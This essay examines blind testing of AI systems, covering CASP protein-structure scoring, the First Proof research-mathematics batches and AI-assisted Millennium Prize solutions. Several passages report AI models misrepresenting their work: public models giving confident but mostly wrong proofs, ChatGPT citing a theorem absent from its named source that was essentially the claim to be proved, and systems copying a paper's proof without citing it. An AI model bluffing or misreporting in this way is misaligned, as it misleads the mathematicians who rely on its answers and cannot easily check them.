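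The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". A computer lays the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as it can. It then measures how far each amino acid in the prediction, or residue, is from its true position, using one particular carbon atom to mark the spot. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

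Here P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström of their true positions, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

Suppose a tiny protein has ten residues, and the prediction misplaces them by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5, 3.8, 5.2, 7.1 and 30 ångströms.

| Threshold | Residues within it | Percentage |
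|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 3 of 10 | 30 |
| 2 ångströms | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| 4 ångströms | 7 of 10 | 70 |
| 8 ångströms | 9 of 10 | 90 |

The score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4, or 60 out of 100. (The real program looks for the best overlay separately at each threshold, but the arithmetic is the same.)

CASP doesn't simply average the errors, because one loose end of the chain can double the average. For this protein, the average error is 2.7 ångströms without the last residue and 5.4 with it. Under GDT_TS, a badly misplaced residue lowers this protein's score by 10 points, however far away it is.

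Predictions are scored against experimental structures, so nobody has to judge whether one is "substantial progress", the phrase that made OpenAI's October results hard to count. But the experimental structures contain small errors, so a perfect prediction would not score exactly 100. In 2024 the predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest possible corrections to three experimental structures. Once programs are about as accurate as the experiments, the score can no longer show which program is better.

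The scoring isn't completely fixed beforehand either. Assessors can add measures they consider appropriate, which would be a serious loophole if a company were grading its own system. This is less of a problem in CASP because the assessors don't compete in the category they judge and don't know whose work they are scoring. CASP also applies the previous round's criteria where possible, so readers can see what difference a new measure makes.

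### AlphaFold's results and why people believed them

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018 with its program AlphaFold and did best on the hardest targets. CASP regards that round as the first in which programs correctly predicted the overall fold of most proteins. The predictions were still too rough in their details to replace experiments.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92, and many of its structures were about as accurate as experimental ones. John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded CASP, said that year that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, he recalls the improvement as "just astonishing" because it was so large and brought predictions so close to the experimental limit.

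Many experts accepted the result within days of its announcement on 30 November, although DeepMind didn't publish its full method until the following July. They could rule out the usual explanations for a suspiciously good score without seeing the code, because DeepMind hadn't chosen the proteins, couldn't have looked up their structures, and couldn't leave out the ones it got wrong. Rival teams had spent the summer on the same targets and knew how hard they were.

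The laboratories that had supplied the targets could also compare the predictions with their own data. *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021) collects these laboratories' analyses. One of the laboratories, Andrei Lupas's in Tübingen, had been stuck on a protein for about a decade and worked out its structure with the help of AlphaFold 2's prediction.

In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph reports that Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein structure because a clean test would "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded. A company that tests its system only on problems it chose can mislead its own staff as well as the public.

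Critics mostly accepted the score but argued about what it meant. DeepMind had entered AlphaFold 2 as a human team, so the result didn't show what the program could do without human supervision, although the company later reported that an improved version did equally well without intervention. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, which some biologists consider the real folding problem. Many proteins also change shape as they work, or work only when joined to other molecules. Randolph says "largely solved" applies to a specific benchmark, not to structural biology as a whole.

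### Harder targets after 2020

In 2022, CASP's organisers dropped three established categories and piloted tests of RNA (a relative of DNA that also folds), small molecules attached to proteins, and molecules with several shapes. They could have kept testing mainly single proteins and reporting scores above 90 every two years. Complexes, in which several protein chains fit together, had been a category since 2014, and predictions of how the chains touch became far more accurate in 2022 as teams adapted AlphaFold 2.

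The field looked much less impressive in the 2024 round than in the headlines about AlphaFold. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes over 128,000 submissions from 110 research groups. The table combines that overview with two reports by the round's assessors, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*.

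| What teams had to predict in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | No fold missed, but almost no improvement since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups were highly accurate on slightly more than half |
| Complexes with antibodies or similar molecules | A group with an "impressive" record still did poorly on three of eight |
| RNA | Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known |
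| Position of a small molecule on a protein | AlphaFold 3 was within about 1 ångström roughly half the time |
| How tightly the small molecule binds | Poor, even when teams received the true structure |
| Proteins and other molecules with several shapes | One highly accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape, among ten targets |

Some of these figures come from very few targets. If the antibody group succeeded on five targets out of eight, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 24% to 91%. CASP can remove the bias that comes from teams choosing their own problems, but estimates based on so few targets are still imprecise.

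In CASP reports, Kryshtafovych and colleagues often give the best score that any group achieved on each target. No single team achieved all of these scores, because different teams did best on different targets. For the small molecules, at least one group submitted an accurate prediction for almost every target, but most individual methods failed on many of them. A drug company that can run only one program would do considerably worse than these combined results.

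The organisers also made the 2024 round more realistic by initially withholding how many copies of each protein a complex contained, which a working scientist may not know. They had given teams this information in earlier rounds. Many groups worked out the numbers correctly for about 70% of the targets, usually by looking at related complexes.

For 2026, the organizers asked laboratories for antibody complexes, RNA, very large proteins and other targets that current programs find difficult. Their rule of thumb was that a protein probably isn't hard enough if AlphaFold 3 can already model it well. Choosing targets this way is sensible if the aim is to encourage progress, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If the organizers leave out the proteins AlphaFold 3 gets right, its average will fall even though the program hasn't changed, and a rival that fails on different proteins will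 look better by comparison. A lower score in 2026 therefore wouldn't be evidence that the field has gone backwards.

CASP's 2026 round had 269 registered groups, including 74 servers. Predictions closed in September, and the organisers planned to release the results one day before a conference that began on 30 November. That day Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, announced that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising structure. Mao and Yang's source was the supercomputing centre, which listed its wins. This is selective reporting too, but it does less harm than usual because readers can look up the team's other rankings.

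### Money, and the companies that stay away

CASP costs little by the standards of the AI industry. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) granted it $638,990 in 2024 for a project that ended on 31 May 2025, according to the NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The organisers still ran the 2026 round, and their website still names one of the NIH's institutes as a sponsor. But a test that relies on renewable grants can shut down when one ends. D3R, which ran similar tests of how drugs attach to proteins, is no longer active.

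AI companies could easily fund CASP. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced in November 2026 that it had raised $5 billion in Series C funding (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). That is about 7,800 times CASP's grant for 2024. However, companies would then be funding the organization that judges their entries. Passing the money through independent non-profit institutions, as AGMAI suggested for mathematics, would reduce that problem.

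DeepMind, the most prominent company, no longer competes. It did not enter AlphaFold in 2022, and in 2024 AlphaFold 3 served as a standard for comparison, which was possible because DeepMind had put it on a public server. AlphaFold 3 did slightly worse than the best group on single proteins and comfortably beat every entrant at placing small molecules. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team. Moult told Randolph that this was "not surprising", since the company had done what it set out to do.

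A company's absence from blind testing is a bigger problem when outsiders can't run its program. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page report on a new proprietary system, IsoDDE. The company reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how small molecules attach to proteins. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi called it a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Patsnap Synapse quotes another scientist, Walters, who pointed out that the company hadn't explained how it separated its training data from its test data, which made the performance hard to judge.

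DeepMind also withheld most of its method for a while in 2020, but nobody had to ask how it had separated its training data from the test data, because the test structures weren't public. IsoDDE may well be as good as its makers report. A blind round would let them prove it without revealing the method, although they would risk failing publicly.

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released results suggesting that their general AI models could predict protein structures without a specialised program. Zheng (2026) tested 12 coding agents on targets from CASP's 2024 round in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. The answers to the 2024 targets had been public for some time, so even the lower score could partly reflect memorised answers. Ouyang argues in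 *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that the models do rely on memory.

Testing on recent proteins makes it less likely that a model saw the structures in training, but doesn't rule it out. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) used structures released on or after 1 August 2026 and acknowledges this limitation. A CASP round would be more convincing, but predictions for 2026 had already closed when these claims appeared, and the next round is due in 2028, which is a very long wait in AI. CAMEO, a related project, avoids this wait by automatically sending servers the sequences of structures that the Protein Data Bank is about to release each week.

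### Where else the design could work

CASP depends on a steady supply of protein structures that have been solved but not published. Months often pass between solving a structure and publishing it, and laboratories lose little by letting CASP use it as a prediction problem during that time. Drug companies also hold unpublished structures. In 2024, Roche and Idorsia provided CASP with 228 structures of small molecules attached to proteins.

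Unpublished answers are useful only if no contestant has seen them, and this is becoming harder to guarantee. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention that OpenFold3, an AI project, is working with drug companies to train on their private data. A scientist at Takeda suspected that Isomorphic Labs might have obtained similar data for IsoDDE. Organizers of a future CASP may have to ask the companies that supply targets which AI developers already have access to those targets.

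The design also needs an objective score and a community that controls the test. At CASP, academics organise the rounds, outside laboratories supply the problems and independent scientists score the entries. No single competitor chooses the targets or decides who won, though contestants have some influence through the scientific advisory board. The 2026 board includes David Baker, who leads a rival group, and John Jumper, a co-creator of AlphaFold 2, who is listed under Google DeepMind.

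Other biologists have copied the arrangement. CAPRI, which tests predictions of how proteins attach to each other, has run for almost 25 years. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era* reports that human experts still did better than AI on CAPRI's difficult targets, particularly those with antibodies or nucleic acids, though that evaluation covered only 11 targets. RNA-Puzzles tests predictions of RNA structure. In CAFA, which began in 2010, teams predict what proteins do before laboratories have found out, so there are no answers to leak before the deadline.

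Some other areas of AI could meet the conditions. Software companies fix thousands of bugs in private code. They could give contestants a bug before publishing the fix, and use hidden tests to check whether an AI system's fix works. But they might hesitate to show their code to AI developers, and no neutral organization yet runs such a contest, as CASP does for protein structure prediction. Security researchers also know of flaws that they have reported but vendors haven't yet fixed. These could serve as unpublished answers, but sharing them with contestants could help attackers.

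Tests of writing or medical advice lack an objective score, so they need panels of judges, who may disagree. A computer can often check a proof of an open problem in mathematics, but nobody knows beforehand whether the problem is solvable or how hard it is. A score of zero might therefore mean that the system is weak or that the problems are impossible. Mathematicians can get closer to CASP's design by using problems they have solved but not yet published.

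## Blind testing of research mathematics by First Proof

First Proof collects results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, and sets them as problems for AI systems. Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, who lead the project, ran three batches of ten problems in 2026 and changed the rules considerably as they went.

The project began partly out of distrust. Daniel Spielman of Yale, who helped set the first batch of problems, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all papers about using language models in mathematics came from the companies that make the models. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said.

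### February: a week to try, and no grades

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians published ten problems and posted encrypted proofs, to be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. The problems were lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one and seldom publish separately. Anyone could try them with any AI system. According to the project's website, an AI should not rely on people for any mathematical idea, but nobody enforced this, and the organisers didn't grade the answers.

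In First Proof's own tests, public models gave confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. One of the two was less impressive because a nearly identical proof already existed. An archived sketch of a proof for another problem, from Martin Hairer's site, was also online, so an unpublished answer can evidently leak before anyone thinks of using it in a test. The models failed to fill in the sketch's gaps.

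OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew that claim for Problem 2 and put the number at five or more, with others still under review.

OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. They had also asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts, and had picked the best of a few attempts for some problems. The model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on, so the five solutions came from several versions. The company admitted that its process "was not as clean as we would like". The mathematician Michael Harris, introducing Kolda's *The Future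 of Math Research in the Age of AI*, called the human input "strictly against the rules". Asking for a clearer write-up may be harmless, but suggesting which strategy to pursue is hard to describe as anything but mathematical help.

Google's attempt was cleaner. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that they pasted the problems unaltered into Aletheia, a research agent, and did not intervene until it had finished. A majority of the experts they consulted judged six of its answers correct, though the vote on Problem 8 was five to two. The two dissenters found no error but thought the proof lacked detail.

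Google solved six problems by running two versions of Aletheia and having its own experts choose the better answer to each. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, so a mathematician with access to only one would have had a lower score and would have had to identify the bad answers without help. Neither version answered the other four problems, so there were no bad answers to check on those.

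Feng and colleagues e-mailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, as Abouzaid later confirmed. This ruled out copying from the official proofs, but selection was still possible. Google chose the graders, some of whom had ties to the company, and Feng and colleagues warn that their results don't represent all of Google's efforts on the problems.

If both companies judged their answers correctly, they solved eight of the ten problems between them, while the public models solved two. Some of this gap must come from human hints, repeated attempts and choosing among answers, and nobody can say how much, so it doesn't measure how far ahead the companies' private models were.

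### June: the organisers run the systems

For the second batch, the organisers decided to run every system themselves because they saw no other way to be sure about prompts and human involvement (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

The organisers asked mathematicians for problems whose proofs were at most eight pages long and had never appeared online. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Anna Gilbert, one of the contributors, recalls about 20 candidates. In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models whose providers had agreed not to retain the text. They then discarded two problems, and the models solved none of the ten that the organisers eventually chose. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so it was first given the problems in the real test.

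Each contributor also registered a statement about how novel the proof was, how it worked and how hard the problem seemed. This made it harder to conclude that a problem had been easy just because a machine had solved it.

Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system received a file with all ten problems and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. It could call only publicly available models. Its makers had to let First Proof publish the code, the logs and every answer, so they could not hide a failure once they had entered.

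The systems produced 39 answers. The organisers gave each answer a random animal name and sent it to two or three specialists from a group of 30, who did most of their work at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Referees could rate an answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected, and the first two ratings counted as a pass. When referees weren't sure whether a gap was minor, the organisers asked if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the fix themselves. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its writing or citations were poor.

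| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone (OpenAI) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. News reports differed on the best score by a single system. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported a score of six for ProofCouncil, whereas Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT.

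ProofCouncil solved six problems (1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9) according to the official verdicts. It submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade on that problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. That is a sensible guess, but Problem 6 can't be counted as a seventh success without an answer to grade.

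According to a footnote, however, ChatGPT's own answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, which the organisers counted. If neither system had received credit for that problem, the scores would have been six and four, and if both had, seven and five. Scientific American printed the same ranges but attributed them to borderline grades. First Proof also seems to have wavered on the scores, because its October announcement described ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before.

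The quality of the passing answers varied widely. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, took a different route from the human proof and proved slightly more. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. On Problem 2, the three successful systems followed the outline of a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused even the paper's labels without citing it. The referees noted that such copying would probably get a human author's paper rejected at once, but the answers passed because the mathematics was right.

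Some failures would be easy for a busy reader to miss. For Problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that does not appear in the paper it named as the source. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and it deduced the answer from it in a few lines.

It also wasn't always clear what would count as a complete solution. Problem 3 was to determine the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and its authors had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which missed the authors' main idea but contained something new. The referees all agreed, and I would not call their verdict unfair, but a Lean checker could not have produced it.

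The registered statements allow a rough comparison between what people and machines found hard.

| Problem | Time the authors reported or expected | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 10 (von Neumann algebras) | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
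| 5 (random heat equation) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | Four to five months for two people | 2 of the 3 that answered |

Apart from the two quickest problems, the human effort a problem took was a poor predictor of whether AI would solve it. Williams told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but weren't necessarily harder. With so few problems this is only a hunch, though it fits what happened on Problem 2.

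### October: a penalty for wrong answers

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and about 30 referees graded the answers at Carnegie Mellon University a few days later. The referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The table combines that paper's figures with the list of entrants in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

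| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with help from several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) put the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, or about $5 for each of Astra's correct answers. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra for an additional $1,852, or about $926 each. An elaborate harness didn't always help, since MerLean used the same model as OpenAI's entry and solved three fewer problems.

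Humanize, built on Kimi K3, was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and all its answers contained major errors. Referees thought it generally weaker than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lag much further behind in research mathematics than on general tests. That may be right, but the evidence is one model in one harness, and another team might have got better results from Kimi K3.

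Negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering raises a system's score on average only when it has a better than even chance of being right. Siege was the only entrant whose results show caution. It answered five problems and got three right. But a blank and a wrong answer both add nothing to the headline count of solved problems, so a company that cares mostly about headlines still has an incentive to guess.

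Citations had improved since June but were still not good. Referees considered them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

The next batch is due in the first half of January 2027. First Proof plans to test open-weight and leading commercial systems separately to find out how the open-weight ones fail.

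### What nine out of ten is worth

By the exact method used earlier for small tests, ProofCouncil's score of 9 out of 10 gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 99.7% for its true success rate. It may solve nearly all problems of this kind or fail on almost half. Humanize's score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%, so ProofCouncil is almost certainly the better of the two.

ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be due to chance. Suppose the two systems differed on only two problems and ProofCouncil solved both. If they were equally good, one or the other would win both problems half the time. First Proof would need about 60 problems per system to tell a true success rate of 70% from one of 90% with reasonable reliability. For five systems, that means 300 answers and at least 600 referee reports, and Williams already describes grading AI proofs as "kind of a painful, thankless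 task".

Pooling six batches would supply enough problems, but both the systems and the test change between batches. The page limit for human proofs rose from 5 to 8 and then 12, and the grading scale changed. In June the contributors also screened out problems that current models could solve, which can hide progress, as at CASP.

ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own. Even if the two batches were equally hard, luck could explain it, since 15 successes scattered at random over 20 problems would put nine or more in the second batch about 15% of the time. ProofCouncil also spent about 40% less in October, which is stronger evidence. Running one old system on every new set of problems would be an inexpensive way to compare the difficulty of the batches. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which cost $117 for ten problems in June, would have been a natural choice.

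A score also stops being blind once the solutions are public. *Continual Graph Memory* describes running another harness, Ansatz, on the October problems after their release and having a second language model compare the results with the published answers. The paper states that this is not a review of the proofs. A score obtained this way and ProofCouncil's nine come from different tests.

### The models that stay outside

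First Proof accepts only public models because it wants to tell mathematicians about tools they can use. In June, this rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests of AI, told Castelvecchi that he wished the companies' internal models had been included, to find out "where the actual frontier currently is".

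The loss is serious for anyone trying to check the companies' boldest claims. OpenAI published its 372 results on 6 October, the day after First Proof finished testing GPT-6 Astra, but those results came from an internal model. The blind test therefore evaluated a different system from the one that produced the famous theorems.

Outsiders can test an unreleased model if its owner agrees, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with GPT-6 Astra. First Proof could offer companies a separate category with the same time limit and duty to publish every answer. This category would be less open, since outsiders couldn't rerun the test and a company might decline to release full logs. Its results would still be far more informative than the February claims.

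### Money and loyalties

First Proof asks for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it considers testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both donated, and Anthropic did so in June without entering a model. Google.org, the US defence research agency DARPA and two philanthropic funds also supported the October batch.

In June the foundation spent the companies' donations on creating problems and assessing answers, including modest research funding for referees. It did not use them to pay its editors or directors, and it publishes its expenses. These are good safeguards against a company buying a grade, but they do less to reduce the foundation's dependence on its donors. If it needs their money next year, it may hesitate to adopt a rule they dislike, such as a requirement to enter.

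Blind grading offers some protection, but only the referees were blinded. The editors who issued the final verdicts knew which system had written each answer. This probably made little difference in June, since the published summaries describe no answer on which referees split between a pass and a fail. It could matter in a closer contest, and the editors could avoid the problem by looking up the systems' names only after deciding.

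The June contributors promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The promise did not cover work before or after that period. Gilbert describes contributors as anxious to avoid conflicts of interest, and compares the danger with that of drug companies sponsoring researchers or even designing the trials.

Academic entrants can have ties too. According to Aarhus University, Gergely Bérczi of the ProofCouncil team also co-authored a Google DeepMind paper on another mathematical AI system. Terence Tao, who in July cited First Proof as an example of a controlled test, was one of the senior researchers behind UCLA's June entry. Neither tie is a reason to doubt the scores, which other people assigned.

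### Whether the scores predict usefulness

GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 First Proof problems, whereas a pre-release version solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. The results are compatible because somebody had already found a proof of at most 12 pages for every First Proof problem, while the Erdős problems were still open.

A working mathematician's next problem usually lies in between. It may be no harder than a First Proof lemma, but nobody can promise that the statement has a short proof, or even that it is true. Four of the ten June problems specified which statement to prove, and real research rarely starts with that much information. First Proof also leaves out finding good questions and definitions, which its organisers consider at least as important as proving things but don't yet know how to test.

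Checking the answers also takes time. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the June batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A system that is right seven times out of ten may save a specialist weeks, but a non-specialist may spend a week on each of the three wrong answers.

A field experiment could settle the question. Mathematicians would register the lemmas they needed for their current work before trying to prove them. For each lemma, a random draw would assign them a system with a high First Proof score, one with a lower score, or no AI at all. They would record the hours until they had a proof that a colleague accepted, or until they gave up, including hours spent on wrong answers. If the higher-scoring systems saved more time over several hundred lemmas, the scores would help a department decide what to buy. If mathematicians using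 ProofCouncil finished no sooner than those using GPT-6 Astra alone, two extra problems out of ten would hardly justify paying fifty times as much.

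## Who chooses the problems, and what their lists measure

A fair comparison of AI systems needs a fair list of problems, and it isn't obvious that anyone can write one. The most famous list in mathematics, the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is older than any of the systems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced the problems in Paris on 24 May 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

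Four mathematicians on the Clay Mathematics Institute's scientific board, Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten, chose the seven prize problems after consulting colleagues. The institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they wanted to record some of the hardest questions of the time and to show the public that mathematics was far from finished, so they were not designing a test.

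### Two solutions and no prize money

The current rules date from 2018. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute then considers the solution worth detailed study, it is examined by a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. The institute takes no submissions and doesn't have to explain its decisions.

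The rules also guard against answers that are correct but trivial, as many of the AI answers to Erdős problems were. For most of the seven problems, a counterexample that shows only that the question needs rewording can earn its finder a small prize from other funds, while the million-dollar prize stays on offer.

In 2026 AI systems helped resolve two of the six problems still open. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The system proved that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Alpöge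 produced with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

Nobody has received a prize for either. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim one, and the two-year wait rules out any award before late 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but kept its rules. It still wants the broad acceptance that comes from human understanding, which a Lean certificate can't provide.

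The list's age makes it especially useful as a test of AI, because nobody in 2000 could have picked the problems to make a language model look good or bad. The institute also published an official description of each problem, which fixed in advance what would count as a solution. The description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one is enough. OpenAI's system proved two of them, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Its proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force, but the problem counts as solved because the official description, written 26 years earlier, allows one.

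### A target without a budget

A famous list of problems doesn't limit how often people try or how much they spend, and nobody has to report a failure. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one attempt, which shows how much the list leaves unspecified.

On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, a few other high-impact problems and some easier ones. About 100 agents soon settled one of the easier problems, which concerned fluids without friction. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They switched to a further trained version of the model partway through, and used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas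 between groups. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

The system solved one of six Millennium problems, but the researchers cut short its work on the other five. That was a sensible way to get a problem solved, but it makes one in six a poor measure of the system's success rate, because nobody knows what it would have done with equal effort on each. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried the other five, though the list's rules did not require it to.

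The cost also depends on what one counts. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million and everything else $8.5 million.

Earlier human work made a large difference too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's system and a rival effort by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University both relied heavily on a strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Alpöge and Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products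 in their research. OpenAI denied seeing their work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.

For the Riemann proof, by contrast, Alpöge proposed the initial strategy and worked with the AI for about six weeks, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). "AI helped to solve two Millennium problems in 2026" is therefore a sound existence claim, but it doesn't support a success rate of two in six, because the two solutions had no common budget or level of human help. OpenAI's agents had also worked on the Riemann hypothesis in September without solving it, less than three months before Alpöge announced the proof.

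### Open problems that a program can mark

Epoch AI has built several tests under the name FrontierMath. One of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began with a pilot of 14 problems and had grown to about 50 by its full launch in July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik decides which are notable enough to include.

Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers:

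- Moderately interesting: someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output.
- Major advance: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would make time to understand the outline of the solution.
- Breakthrough: most mathematicians would want to know about it, and it might be one of the year's best results.

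Epoch accepts a problem only if a computer program can check the answer. For example, one third-tier problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A program can check a candidate quickly, but no known method can find a polynomial that works.

In the article introducing its *FrontierMath* pilot, Epoch AI described the test as "a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems". It also said in advance that it would think less of a solution if a human had supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper already contained most of the solution, or a supercomputer had simply searched for the answer. Stating these objections beforehand makes it harder for anyone to belittle a solution later with a new one.

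The test can show whether AI has solved any problem in a given tier, but Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores for individual systems. Some of the problems are probably impossible, and Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% have no solution it could accept. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch also removes each problem once someone solves it, so later models are tested on a different list.

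### One test, several scores

Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős, a test of 68 difficult problems, produces percentage scores. GPT-6 Astra's official score was two out of 68, and further attempts raised its total to five.

Adamczewski and Bloom published the costs, so readers can work out the score under other rules. In the official run, the two successes cost $218 and $247, and the disproof that went over the limit cost $405.

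| Rule | Problems solved | Headline score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, up to $200 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
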